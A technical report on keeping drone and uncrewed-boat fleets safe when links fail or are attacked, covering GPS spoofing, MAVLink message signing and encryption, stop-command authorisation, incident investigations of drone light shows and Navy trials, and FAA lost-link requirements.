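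Putting the fleet on a separate section of the network and filtering traffic stopped interference from other devices, with no measurable delay. Restricting access to the control functions reduced the second risk. Both measures depend on how the mobile network is configured, which a drone operator may not be able to inspect.

### False positions on the way home

A spoofer transmits false satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones. Suppose these signals make drone 12's receiver report a position 300 metres east of the true one. When the drone tries to return home, the autopilot steers until the reported position matches home, so the drone arrives 300 metres west of it. The geofence uses the same false position, so it may not detect the error. A false position beyond the outer boundary could trigger flight termination while the drone is still over the work site.

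Small position errors matter more in a swarm because its members react to one another's positions. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defences for single drones ignore offsets of up to about 10 metres because they look like ordinary positioning errors. If two drones try to stay 15 metres apart and one position is wrong by 10 metres, the real gap could be 5 metres.

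The drone can compare the satellite position with a position estimated from its motion sensors, but the error in that estimate grows quickly. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 1,250 metres after 500 seconds, the duration of the flight home in the battery example. This check would detect a sudden 300-metre jump in the satellite position but could miss a gradual shift. A ground-tracking camera can correct the motion-sensor error, though less reliably over water or in fog. Sharifi and colleagues list combined satellite and motion-sensor checks for low-cost autopilots as future research.

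A sensitive check for false position signals gives attackers another failsafe to trigger, because a crude false signal could force down a drone with no other source of position. The drone should try its other sensors before it descends.

An attacker might also change the destination instead of the position. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) notes that users can set the home position, geofence and mission over the same MAVLink interface. Regular updates to return plans therefore need authentication, or proof of who sent them. Each drone could also reject any landing site that the operator didn't approve before takeoff, although this would rule out a new site found in an emergency.

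Field evidence for spoofing is harder to interpret than the experiments. Ukrainian military drones repeatedly strayed into Finland and the Baltic states in 2026. At least four entered Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November, during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). The incursions are well documented, but their cause is less certain. A Ukrainian official blamed Russian spoofing (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*), though Ukraine has an obvious interest in that explanation. Latvian authorities also considered Russian electronic warfare a possible cause of an August incursion (Enikos, 2026, *Συναγερμός στη Βαλτική*). These drones were flying towards targets, so the cases provide little evidence about return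 flights.

The causes of two older incidents are also uncertain. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the capture of a US RQ-170 surveillance drone to jamming and spoofing. Iran claimed to have brought it down electronically in 2011, but US officials blamed a malfunction. The survey also mentions an S-100 drone that hit its control vehicle in South Korea in 2012, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military was reportedly investigating whether North Korean interference with satellite navigation had contributed.

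### Forged and replayed commands

An attacker can forge a command or replay a recording of a genuine one, and without authentication a drone can't distinguish either from a real order. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, anyone with access to an unsigned MAVLink interface can send PX4 any message, including one that opens a command shell. The entry gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

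MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), the corresponding vulnerability record, listed no known exploitation when it appeared in March 2026. That is weak reassurance, because Sharifi and colleagues found that the usual databases rarely record drone attacks. They also describe security tests at a drone-swarm competition in which testers compromised two models of small drone, partly with forged control messages. These sources document no fleet hijacked that way in the field.

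An attacker could also suppress a failsafe. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) argues that forged heartbeats could hide a takeover, but it leaves testing its proposed attacks to future work. Forged lease renewals would be similarly dangerous because they would keep a drone working after the operator had tried to stop it.

Encrypting the radio link protects only part of a command's route. In a third 5G experiment, Sonaglio and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled a legitimate base station, where the radio encryption ends. The attacker rewrote a navigation command and diverted the simulated drone, while the operator's session looked normal. Encrypting the next part of the network did not prevent the attack. Signing the command at the ground station did, because the drone could detect the alteration.

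### What MAVLink signing protects

MAVLink 2 can add 13 bytes to each message: one to identify the link, six for a timestamp and six for a signature. The sender and receiver share a secret key of 32 bytes. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines the signature as

first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link ID + timestamp)

The plus signs mean joining the data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard function that turns the joined data into a short fingerprint. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. An attacker without the key who made 1,000 random guesses a second would need about 9,000 years on average to get one right.

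The timestamp prevents most replays. A drone rejects a message older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind its own clock. But an attacker who blocks a signed command and every later message could still deliver that command up to a minute late. At 20 metres per second, the drone may have flown 1,200 metres by then. Movement orders therefore need the short expiry time recommended earlier, even when they are validly signed.

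Restarting a drone can weaken this protection. According to an older version of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, pulling out the battery typically resets the stored timestamp to the time when the user installed the key. Until the drone obtains the correct time, it may accept old recorded messages. Drones get fresh batteries several times a day, so the fleet's software should check each drone's clock before takeoff.

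Signing doesn't encrypt messages, and it can't stop a jammer or someone who controls the ground station and its key. According to the older PX4 instructions, the autopilot also accepts some messages unsigned because their senders may be unable to sign them. These messages include collision warnings and position reports from nearby aircraft. A false traffic report might therefore trigger an avoidance action even on a signed link, which is a good reason to respond to traffic with a hold rather than termination.

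The extra bytes from signatures matter on a slow radio. At 50 messages a second, signatures take up 5.2 kilobits per second. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) gives data rates of 19.2 to 250 kilobits per second for common drone radios, so signing could use 27% of the capacity on the slowest radios and 2% on the fastest. In the 5G test-bed, signing caused no visible delay.

### One key or twenty?

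Giving all twenty drones the same key is convenient, but one captured drone can expose the other nineteen. PX4 stores the key on a memory card, and anyone holding the card can read it. MAVLink's documentation allows separate keys, although *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* describes a shared key as a requirement of MAVLink signing. MAVLink's standard C and Python libraries limit each link to one key.

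If each drone has its own key, the server has to sign twenty copies of a fleet-wide hold. If every pair of drones also needed its own key to exchange messages, the fleet would need 190 more. As a compromise, the designer could give each drone its own key for movement and termination commands, and give the whole fleet one shared key that works only for hold commands. Someone who captured a drone could then interrupt the others but not redirect them. MAVLink signing doesn't restrict a key to certain commands, so the designer would have to add that rule.

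Keys also need maintenance. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* explains that the autopilot doesn't change keys automatically. If every ground station loses the key, someone has to delete it from each drone's memory card or reinstall each drone's software through a physical connection. ArduPilot's *Packet Signing* warns that the setup command sends the key to the vehicle unencrypted, so the user should install the key over a secure connection.

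### What encryption costs

Encryption hides the drones' positions and orders from an eavesdropper. Dixit, Ananthapadmanabhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Cipher for Enhancing MAVLink Security*, measured its cost on a real quadcopter flying a route with 13 waypoints. They flew the route twice with each cipher:

| Link | Processor use | Measured power | Extra memory used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 33.70% | 13.6 mW | None |
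| ChaCha20, an established cipher | 36.12% | 21.4 mW | 0.196% |
| MAVShield, the team's own cipher | 34.69% | 14.4 mW | 0.024% |

ChaCha20's power figure is 57% higher than the original 13.6 milliwatts, a difference of 7.8 milliwatts. Over an hour, that difference would use about 0.004% of the quadcopter's battery. The 57% increase applies to only a small part of the aircraft's total consumption, since 13.6 milliwatts couldn't keep it in the air.

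The rankings are also less certain than the decimals make them look. One cipher used more processor time with a 192-bit key than with a 256-bit key, probably because of variation between flights. *MAVSec* (2019) found that ChaCha20 added almost no overhead in simulation, and the flight results broadly agree. Dixit and colleagues recommend MAVShield, but the randomness tests it passed can't prove that it is secure. MAVShield's slightly lower overhead is a poor reason to choose it over ChaCha20, which cryptographers have studied for much longer.

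The tests omitted much of the work of running a secure fleet. They used a key written into the source code and left the heartbeat unencrypted. ChaCha20 alone also doesn't prevent tampering, because an attacker can change parts of an encrypted message without reading it. The fleet still needs signatures or encryption that includes authentication.

Drones that can't use signing may still detect some attacks. *Mission preserving protocol defense* (2026) describes onboard software that detected floods of heartbeats and dangerous injected commands in under a second, using 16 to 19 MiB of memory and less than 2.5% of one processor core. The software was tested on limited computing resources, not in flight. Detecting abuse also doesn't prove who sent a command.

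### Who should be able to stop the fleet?

An unauthenticated stop command works even if the operator has lost the keys, but anyone with a suitable transmitter can misuse it. But requiring authentication can make a stop command fail in an emergency. When Sonaglio and colleagues set the ground station's clock back to 2020, the drone rejected its genuine, signed commands. Under MAVLink's rules, the ground station should correct its timestamp when it receives a correctly signed message with a later timestamp from the drone, but it can't do this if the downlink has failed.

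The choice also depends on how many people must approve. Suppose each authorised person can respond in time on 95% of occasions, and an attacker has a 1% chance per year of obtaining any given person's key. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Approval required | Stop works when needed | Attacker can trigger it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 95% | 1% |
| Any one of three people | 99.99% | 3% |
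| Both of two people | 90% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three people | 99.3% | 0.03% |

Any one of three people should be able to order a hold, but termination should need two of the three, because a false termination does far more harm than a false hold. The two people need separate devices, because an attacker who has compromised a shared console may be able to supply both approvals.

If a second person takes 15 seconds to approve termination, a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels another 300 metres. The first person should therefore be able to order a hold immediately, while the second considers termination. If the drone ignores the hold, the delay is still a drawback of the two-person rule.

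Fleet-wide orders need an additional limit. The server could apply a termination order to five drones at a time, with 10 seconds between groups in which the operator could cancel. In a fleet of twenty, the last group would stop 30 seconds after the first, which may be too late in a real emergency. A single drone can't detect whether the others have received the same order, so the server has to count the orders. If an attacker controls the server, a separate device has to enforce the limit.

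Ground crews may still need a way to hold a nearby drone without a key. The drone could accept one unsigned 60-second hold per flight if it has enough battery. The drone from the earlier battery example could spare that minute in still air but should refuse the hold in the headwind. An attacker could use up that hold but couldn't repeat it to keep the drone in place.

Leases avoid part of the conflict because a drone needs a valid key to continue its task but not to stop. If the server's key or clock fails, the drones reject its renewals and stop work when their leases expire. An attacker can also stop the work by blocking the renewals.

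## What has gone wrong in real fleets?

A fleet can fail without an attacker. On 14 July 2023, 427 of the 500 drones in a Melbourne light show ended up in the harbour because the wind was stronger than they could fly in. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) considered whether someone had faked the satellite signals, but the positions on the pilot's screen matched security-camera footage. It also found no commands except those from the pilot and the drones' own software.

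Light shows are useful evidence because one pilot launches hundreds of aircraft at once. They are also an extreme kind of fleet. Each drone in the Melbourne show followed its own list of timed waypoints, flew as little as 1.5 metres from its neighbours, and had no sensors for avoiding them. All 500 communicated with a single laptop over one Wi-Fi network.

### Stopping a swarm after launch

The Melbourne drones weighed 725 grams each and had a published wind limit of 8 metres per second. The pilot's laptop recorded its own screen, which let investigators reconstruct the flight almost second by second in the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*:

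| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command, and a ten-second countdown begins |
| About 18:30:35 | The wind reading on the screen reaches 9.9 metres per second |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm leaves the launch area for the show area over the water |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders a hold but has not selected any drones, so nothing happens |
| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches every drone still connected |
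| 18:31:55 | The pilot notices a drone flying away, and the copilot later cuts its motors |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The laptop loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| 18:40:11 | The last working drone returns to the launch point |

The drones received the hold command but couldn't carry it out. To stay in one place, a drone has to fly into the wind as fast as the wind blows. As the swarm moved out over the water, the wind reading rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds. The manufacturer's analysis found motors at full throttle and drones tilted by as much as 53 degrees. The drones could no longer produce enough lift, so they sank towards the water while the screen still showed most of them in hold mode.

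Loss of contact probably resulted from the accident rather than causing it. It began 42 seconds after the successful hold command, when many drones would have been reaching the water. By then, many drones were trying to hold position, some were returning, and others, mostly those with critical faults, were landing where they were. Seven were still trying to perform the show until the pilot ordered them home. Cameras had already recorded drones from the upper layers dropping into the lower ones and colliding.

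The wind reading passed the limit more than half a minute before the drones left the launch area, but neither pilot knew the reading existed. A software update had added it to the top right corner of the screen, with no alarm. Both pilots told investigators they would have ended the show if they had seen it.

Even then, the pilots would have had no good fleet-wide command. Some drones already couldn't hold their positions above the launch site. Ordering the whole swarm to return would probably have caused collisions, so pilots preferred to use that command for single drones or small groups. Landing every drone at once was probably the best choice while they were still above the launch grid, although the wind could have pushed some of them together on the way down.

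The emergency procedure also suited one faulty drone better than many. When a drone's autopilot failed, the pilot had to order it home and, if the order failed, fly it back with a hand controller. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at a time, but this time up to ten appeared. At five seconds each, ten orders would take 50 seconds, longer than the 42 seconds between the hold command and the mass loss of contact.

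The crew had a better chance to prevent the accident before takeoff. Wind readings on the ground were mostly 12 to 14 knots, just under the limit of 15.6, but one gust reached 29. The pilot remarked that nobody had measured the wind at show height. The event plan allowed the crew to send up one drone to test it, but both pilots said they didn't know the plan was attached. The ATSB considers it highly likely that a test drone would have met the same wind as the swarm.

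Several things made it harder to call the show off. The harbour was closed for only 15 minutes, the client was waiting for an answer, and the copilot, who outranked the pilot in the company, said conditions were suitable. A boat's mast stood in the drones' path, and the pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes learning how to move the show around it. The ATSB estimates that someone familiar with the task could have done it in about five minutes.

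The finding that wind caused the accident is strong, because the screen recording, the drones' logs and the weather observations all support it. How individual drones came down is less certain, because the operator downloaded flight logs only from drones that had stayed out of the water, and divers never found 191 of the others.

Investigators also couldn't determine whether any drone left the exclusion zone, the area the crew kept clear of the public. At least 11 crossed the geofence, which was supposed to send them back and cut their motors if they stayed outside. The pilot had left only 47 to 54 metres between the geofence and a public jetty, although the operator's rules required 70 metres for a show at the maximum permitted height. The ATSB calculated that a safe zone in the wind during the show would have needed more than 100 metres. The motor cutoff could therefore have dropped a drone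 on the jetty even if it had worked as designed.

A 500-drone show in Orlando, Florida, failed in December 2024 in a wind of only 6 knots. The setup was at fault, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings. A few drones had not accepted their launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and restarted the whole fleet shortly before the show. Every system then showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. But nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths, so the remaining drones were working and connected but set to fly the wrong paths.

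The show was also rotated by 7 degrees, which brought the geofence too close to the audience. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The crew had set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard of 1 metre, which reduced the safety area further. The layers of drones rose unevenly at takeoff. As the drones moved towards their first picture, some collided and fell, including the one that hit the child. About 48 drones appear to have come down, based on the numbers recovered and missing.

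The pilot watched the remaining drones and let the show finish. Pausing it would have taken several steps, and he judged that recovering drones along their planned paths was more dangerous than letting them continue. This shows that the system had no quick stop that its pilot trusted. The remaining drones all landed without further incident, but that doesn't prove he was right, because nobody knows what a pause would have done.

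In both cities, the swarm showed signs of trouble while it was still near the launch site. A programmed pause at that point would have given the pilots time to react. The drones could be authorized only to hover at first, then move to the show area if the pilot approves, or land if the pilot does nothing for 30 seconds. The Melbourne drones could hover for about 26 minutes and the show needed only 10, so they had time for the pause. The Melbourne operator has since added several go/no-go points to its launch sequence, as well as test flights to measure the wind. The Orlando company proposed that a second person verify the setup before each show.

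An automatic check could also help. The Melbourne software already calculated the wind from the drones' tilt, motor speed and position, so it had the data to warn the pilot, and the manufacturer told the ATSB that an alarm was technically possible. If the software could also block the move to the show area, the crew wouldn't have to notice the alarm during the busiest minute of the flight.

### Radio faults across a whole fleet

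The clearest case of an entire fleet losing contact at once involved boats. In August 2025, the US Navy was testing uncrewed vessels off California when the Starlink satellite network failed worldwide. About two dozen boats lost communications, and the test stopped for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). The article carries a Reuters investigation based on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. The Navy and SpaceX, which runs Starlink, did not comment.

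The outage is a real example of the shared-gateway problem in the power-line fleet. A second Starlink terminal on each boat would not have helped, but a direct radio link to a nearby ship might have.

The boats could float while they waited, but a multicopter with 18 minutes of battery left would have had to land or fly home long before the network recovered. An hour-long outage therefore tests an air fleet's whole stored plan, including the heights and landing pads, not just the hold. The published account is good evidence that a fleet can lose its link all at once, but it provides little evidence about failsafes because it omits what rules the boats followed and whether they drifted towards anything.

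Starlink had also had problems before the outage, for a different reason. In April 2025, the Navy tested boats and flying drones together, and a safety report found that reliance on the network "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The Navy also blamed problems with radios and a network system from two other companies. A link that works well for one vehicle can fail for a fleet because the vehicles share its capacity. If a connection carries 60 megabits per second and each boat sends 4 megabits of video per second, fifteen boats fill it, and a sixteenth can delay every boat's messages. Giving heartbeats and stop commands priority over video would protect them from this congestion, though not from a complete outage, and would use little capacity because the messages are tiny.

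The drone failure that most resembles a shared radio fault is still unexplained. On 25 May 2026, some of the roughly 1,000 drones in a Vivid Sydney festival show over Cockle Bay began to drift out of a double-helix formation. Eighty-nine came down, most of them in the water, and nobody was hurt. Six landed on boardwalks and a bridge, according to Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*. The festival replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks.

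Skymagic, which flew the show, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" in a statement to SBS News (*The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*). The company said the change made some drones' positions less accurate, and those drones began landing automatically. Others reached the geofence, shut down and fell into the water. The problem hadn't appeared in testing, rehearsal or checks just before takeoff.

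The statement doesn't identify which radio signal changed. It could have been the command link, the satellite signals, or the corrections that drones in a show need to fly so close together. In Melbourne, a fixed receiver near the launch site measured the error in the satellite signals, and corrections sent to the drones improved their accuracy from several metres to centimetres. A possible but unconfirmed explanation is that the Sydney drones used a similar system and lost the corrections. Each drone could then still have received satellite signals but been unsure of its position by more than the distance to its neighbour.

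The investigation may settle the question. ATSB (2026) classifies the accident under "Collision with terrain" and "Datalink - RPAS", which covers data links to remotely piloted aircraft. These initial categories show what investigators are examining, not what they have concluded. The ATSB planned to review video and telemetry and interview the people involved, and expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

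Skymagic says that its system reacted "appropriately and safely" and that no drone left the safety boundary. A festival spokesperson also knew of none that had landed outside the exclusion zone. Both statements could be true even though drones hit boardwalks, if the crew had closed them. But the geofence relied on the drones' own position data, which Skymagic describes as compromised, and the company's claim may also rely on that data.

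The festival said that the operators decided to discontinue the show, but the public accounts also don't explain how they brought down the roughly 900 drones that didn't fall, or why the fault affected only one drone in eleven. If the fault was in something all the drones shared, differences in position, in antenna direction or in how close each drone was to a safety threshold could explain why most were unaffected.

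### When stopped vehicles become hazards

In May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 uncrewed boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the US defence company Anduril, when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The crews couldn't get them moving again. The boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel worked through the night until 9 a.m. to tow them ashore. This account is from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), in a passage reproduced by Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*.

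The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats were idled during a Navy exercise. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. Anduril responded to a newspaper's reporting in a blog post, writing "We do fail … a lot", according to the same article.

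Nothing in these accounts suggests that the boats had lost their link. They rejected inputs, which may mean that the messages arrived but the software rejected them. Idling is a reasonable response to an untrusted command, and it would usually be harmless for one boat in open water. But a dozen or more boats idling in the dark among other vessels were a hazard that no individual boat's failsafe could detect. The exact fault remains unclear, though the sailors' warning points to the software's configuration.

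The incident also shows that an operator needs a way to move a stopped vehicle when its main software rejects every command, which the earlier rules about holds don't cover. For a boat, that could be a manual control that bypasses the autonomy software or, failing that, a tow. A multicopter will come down by itself when its battery runs low, so before ordering a hold, the operator needs to plan where it will come down.

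Two more Navy accidents show that a stopped vehicle can still be a hazard. In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat, from a different manufacturer, hit its right side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, as Reuters reported from videos of the collision. Weeks earlier, in a separate test, an uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

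A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Even without a confirmed cause, the sequences of events have clear lessons for drones. When one vehicle stops, the operator should immediately keep the others away from it. Before anyone approaches a stopped vehicle, a physical switch should disconnect its motors, because software that stopped unexpectedly may restart without warning.

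### Safeguards that did not act

A fleet's plan for lost contact depends on each drone carrying it out. In 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link and flew towards restricted airspace near Washington because its return function failed. Only one aircraft was involved, but the case shows that a drone without a link may not behave predictably. Air traffic controllers who expected the aircraft to turn for home would have cleared the wrong airspace.

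An earlier accident at Sydney's Darling Harbour, where the Vivid drones also fell, shows how one fault can disable both normal control and the backup. Electromagnetic interference disabled the compass of a single drone shortly after takeoff. The drone stopped responding to its pilot, accelerated to its maximum speed and shattered a hotel window, and flying glass caused minor injuries to a person inside. Nothing triggered the drone's return-to-home function during the accident, but the ATSB found that the compass failure had disabled that too.

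The Predator crash near Nogales involved a similar dependence, because the aircraft couldn't make the climb in its lost-link procedure without an engine. While the radio works, this kind of fault can go unnoticed until the backup is needed. Drones should therefore check during the flight that their stored response is still possible and report a problem while the operator can still act. If drone 12's compass fails in the power-line example, the control station should show both the compass fault and that the drone can no longer return by itself. The operator could then bring it down before it flies behind the next hill.

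This check is especially valuable in a fleet, where the plan may assign every drone a height and landing time. If one of the twenty can't return, the others may be able to use its slot, but someone must also keep them away from wherever it goes instead.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

The losses at the Melbourne, Orlando and Sydney shows are nearly useless for estimating a failure rate. Together the shows lost about 560 of some 2,000 drones, or 28%, but they are known only because they failed, and the figure leaves out every show that went well. Melbourne's 427 losses also weren't independent failures, since one decision to launch into strong wind explains nearly all of them.

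The number of successful flights is hard to find, and even a clean record may offer little reassurance. The Melbourne pilot had flown 32 training or public shows without an incident. That record is compatible with a risk of serious failure as high as 9% per show, since a pilot facing that risk would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 32 shows without one. This estimate assumes the shows were independent and alike, but they differed in an important way, because the drones had apparently never flown in wind like this.

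The number of failures is also uncertain because some incidents may go unreported. In an ATSB survey of 149 aerial firefighting pilots, 91 had experienced an incident between 2017 and 2022, but only 52 had reported it, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB finds major gap in aerial firefighting incident reporting* (2026). Nobody knows whether drone operators report at the same rate, but if they did, the number who had incidents would be about 1.75 times the number who reported one. A drone that lands safely after losing its link may leave no public trace, unlike the 89 drones that fell in front of a festival crowd.

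Military cases are also reported selectively. The Navy incidents became public because journalists obtained internal documents, videos and accounts from people involved. The incidents happened during tests, where crews try out immature systems and should expect more failures than in normal service. There is no matching count of tests in which the boats kept contact or recovered without trouble.

Calculating a useful rate would require a record of every lost link, including the harmless ones, across a fixed set of operations. It would also require counts of flight hours, drones in the air and separate causes. The most important figure for safety might be the share of lost links after which the stored response failed, but none of these cases supplies it.

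### Five ways a fleet can fail

The cases are more useful for identifying failure modes than for estimating how often they occur. In the table, "stopping only" marks cases that provide evidence about stopping vehicles but that no source attributes to a lost link. The August 2025 outage is the only confirmed case of a lost link across a whole fleet, and it involved boats. The table includes the Amazon MK30 crashes because the drones' motors shut off in response to false information, although the drones were not flying as a fleet.

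| Failure mode | Case | What happened | Was link loss the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared link fails | Navy boats, August 2025 | About two dozen boats lost contact for almost an hour | Yes |
| | Vivid Sydney, May 2026 | 89 of about 1,000 drones came down | Suspected; the company blames a radio change |
| A failsafe does not act | Fire Scout, 2010 | The aircraft flew towards restricted airspace instead of returning | Yes, but for one aircraft |
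| | Single drone at Darling Harbour | A compass fault disabled both control and return | No; evidence about a disabled failsafe |
| A failsafe acts wrongly | Amazon MK30, December 2024 | Two drones cut their motors in the air | Stopping only |
| | Navy boats, May 2025 | Boats rejected commands and idled, possibly because of a configuration error | Stopping only |
| A response is safe for one vehicle but unsafe for many | Melbourne, July 2023 | A return by the whole swarm would probably have caused collisions | Stopping only |
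| | Navy boats, July 2025 | A moving boat hit one that had stalled | Stopping only |
| The operator acts too late | Melbourne, July 2023 | The hold arrived when the drones could no longer hold | Stopping only; contact failed afterwards |
| | Orlando, December 2024 | Drones collided before the pilot could act, and he judged a pause too risky | Stopping only |

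## What do aviation rules and weapons rules require?

The FAA has set lost-link requirements for individual drone designs, but its general rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight is unfinished. One such design is Wing's Hummingbird, a delivery drone that weighs about 15 pounds (7 kilograms), cruises at up to 68 knots and stays below 400 feet. Wing plans to fly it over people, with up to 20 aircraft per pilot. The FAA's conditions for approving the design, published in the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria*, took effect on 12 February 2024 and apply only to this model.

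### What the Hummingbird must do

If Wing's Hummingbird drone loses its command link, it must "automatically and immediately execute a safe predetermined flight, loiter, landing, or termination". Wing chooses the action and must state it in the flight manual. The manual must also define the minimum link performance the pilot needs to be sure of actively controlling the aircraft.

The Hummingbird is not allowed to take off when the link is below that minimum. Wing can either design the aircraft to block such a takeoff or prohibit it in the manual. Blocking it is safer, because a prohibition works only if the pilot notices the weak link and obeys. A block would also close the gap that ArduPilot's failsafe leaves at takeoff.

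The criteria may still allow the waiting periods that air traffic controllers prefer, although the word "immediately" seems to rule them out. A predetermined flight could presumably begin with several minutes on the current route, so the aircraft would start its stored plan at once but turn later. The criteria don't set a number of seconds for any stage.

Wing must show by flight test that a probable failure of the link, satellite positioning, propulsion or control station won't make the aircraft lose control or leave its permitted area. Each test must take place at the most critical phase of flight, with the pilot supervising the maximum number of aircraft. Wing must also demonstrate that the pilot can regain command after a lost link and can safely discontinue a flight. The design must guard against accidentally discontinuing a flight, which is roughly what happened to the two Amazon drones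 that shut off their motors in the air.

To transfer aircraft between control stations, Wing must show that only one station can control an aircraft at a time. This requirement wouldn't have prevented the Nogales crash, where only one console had control and its lever was in the wrong position.

The tests come close to covering a fleet-wide loss of contact but don't clearly require testing for it. A test in which one Hummingbird loses its link while nineteen others fly normally appears to satisfy the wording. The control-station test is more demanding, because a failed station can cut off every aircraft it controls. But the aircraft pass if they stay under control and inside their area, and twenty drones could do that and still arrive at the same landing site at the same time. The separate reliability tests count a collision as a failure, but the criteria don't require a lost link during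 those tests.

In those reliability tests, an emergency landing or unplanned parachute descent outside the operator's recovery area counts as a failure. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, pointed out that some drones monitor their own condition and land early to avoid losing control. It asked the FAA not to count such a landing as a failure if the drone selected a safer place. The FAA refused because these tests measure the aircraft's reliability, while the failure tests measure what happens when something breaks. After a failure, the FAA may reset the accumulated flight hours to zero.

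The FAA's distinction is reasonable, because a drone that keeps making unplanned landings on other people's property isn't reliable, even if it lands gently. But the penalty could tempt a manufacturer to make the health monitor less cautious, because landing early may add months of flying to the test, while an aircraft that keeps flying with a weak motor and gets home passes.

### The pilots' objections

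The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union of airline pilots, sent the FAA dozens of recommendations. The table gives those that bear most on lost contact and fleets:

| ALPA's recommendation | FAA's answer |
|---|---|
| Describe every action the drone will take after the first one, until it has no options left | The flight manual must state the predetermined action, and tests will check it |
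| Make the command link impossible to hack | Wing must already identify, assess and mitigate security risks |
| Set requirements for geofences and for the pilot's ability to reroute the drone | This is too specific for general criteria |
| Study one pilot flying many drones before writing any criteria | Wing must pass its tests at the highest ratio without exceptional piloting skill |
| Always have another person who can intervene | The answer on the pilot ratio doesn't address this |

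ALPA's first recommendation is its strongest, because the criteria don't explicitly require Wing to write down the whole sequence of actions a drone will take after losing its link. A drone that circles has carried out a predetermined action, but it will eventually have to do something else as its battery runs down. No one can demonstrate that a link will never be hacked, so the FAA was right to ask for a risk assessment instead.

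In several answers, the FAA leaves the details to the "means of compliance", the methods Wing will use to show that it meets the criteria. Wing's description of its intended operations is proprietary. The published criteria therefore don't show how the remote pilot would handle twenty aircraft in an outage. They also don't show how long a Hummingbird would circle or where it would land, which a helicopter pilot nearby would want to know.

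The FAA treats 20 aircraft per pilot as the limit for this type of approval. An applicant who wants a different limit must coordinate further with the agency. The simulator study with Wing pilots didn't test lost links, so it gives little reason to relax the limit.

### The unfinished US rule

Most commercial drones in the United States fly under rules called Part 107. As CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, an operator needs an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight under those rules. The FAA (2025) published a proposed replacement for the waiver system, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. It would cover deliveries, farming, surveying and other low-altitude flights, and it would mostly set performance requirements and let operators choose their equipment.

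Congress gave the FAA 16 months from that date to issue a final rule. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The rule was still under review when the deadline passed on 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Everything below describes the proposal, which the final rule may change.

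The proposal would require operators to have procedures for lost communications, according to the FAA's summary. *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute, describes a requirement, called simplified user interaction, that automation keep the drone stable in normal and abnormal conditions without a pilot constantly in control.

Two people would share the responsibility a pilot has today. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and a flight coordinator would directly oversee the aircraft. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Pilot Institute adds that a coordinator would need at least five hours of supervised experience on the make and model of drone.

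According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a coordinator may have no more aircraft than they can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions". The proposal doesn't appear to set a fixed number of drones per person, and the FAA would judge operations with several drones case by case. The proposal does cap the total fleet a company may fly under a simple permit, but this doesn't settle how many drones one coordinator may have. Larger fleets need a certificate with closer oversight.

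The word "emergency" could greatly reduce the number of drones a coordinator may supervise. In the earlier example, one person could look after about 20 drones in normal flight but only 11 after a gateway failure. If the FAA based the coordinator's limit on that outage, the limit would be 11, unless the operator could show that the other nine drones would return safely without individual decisions from the coordinator.

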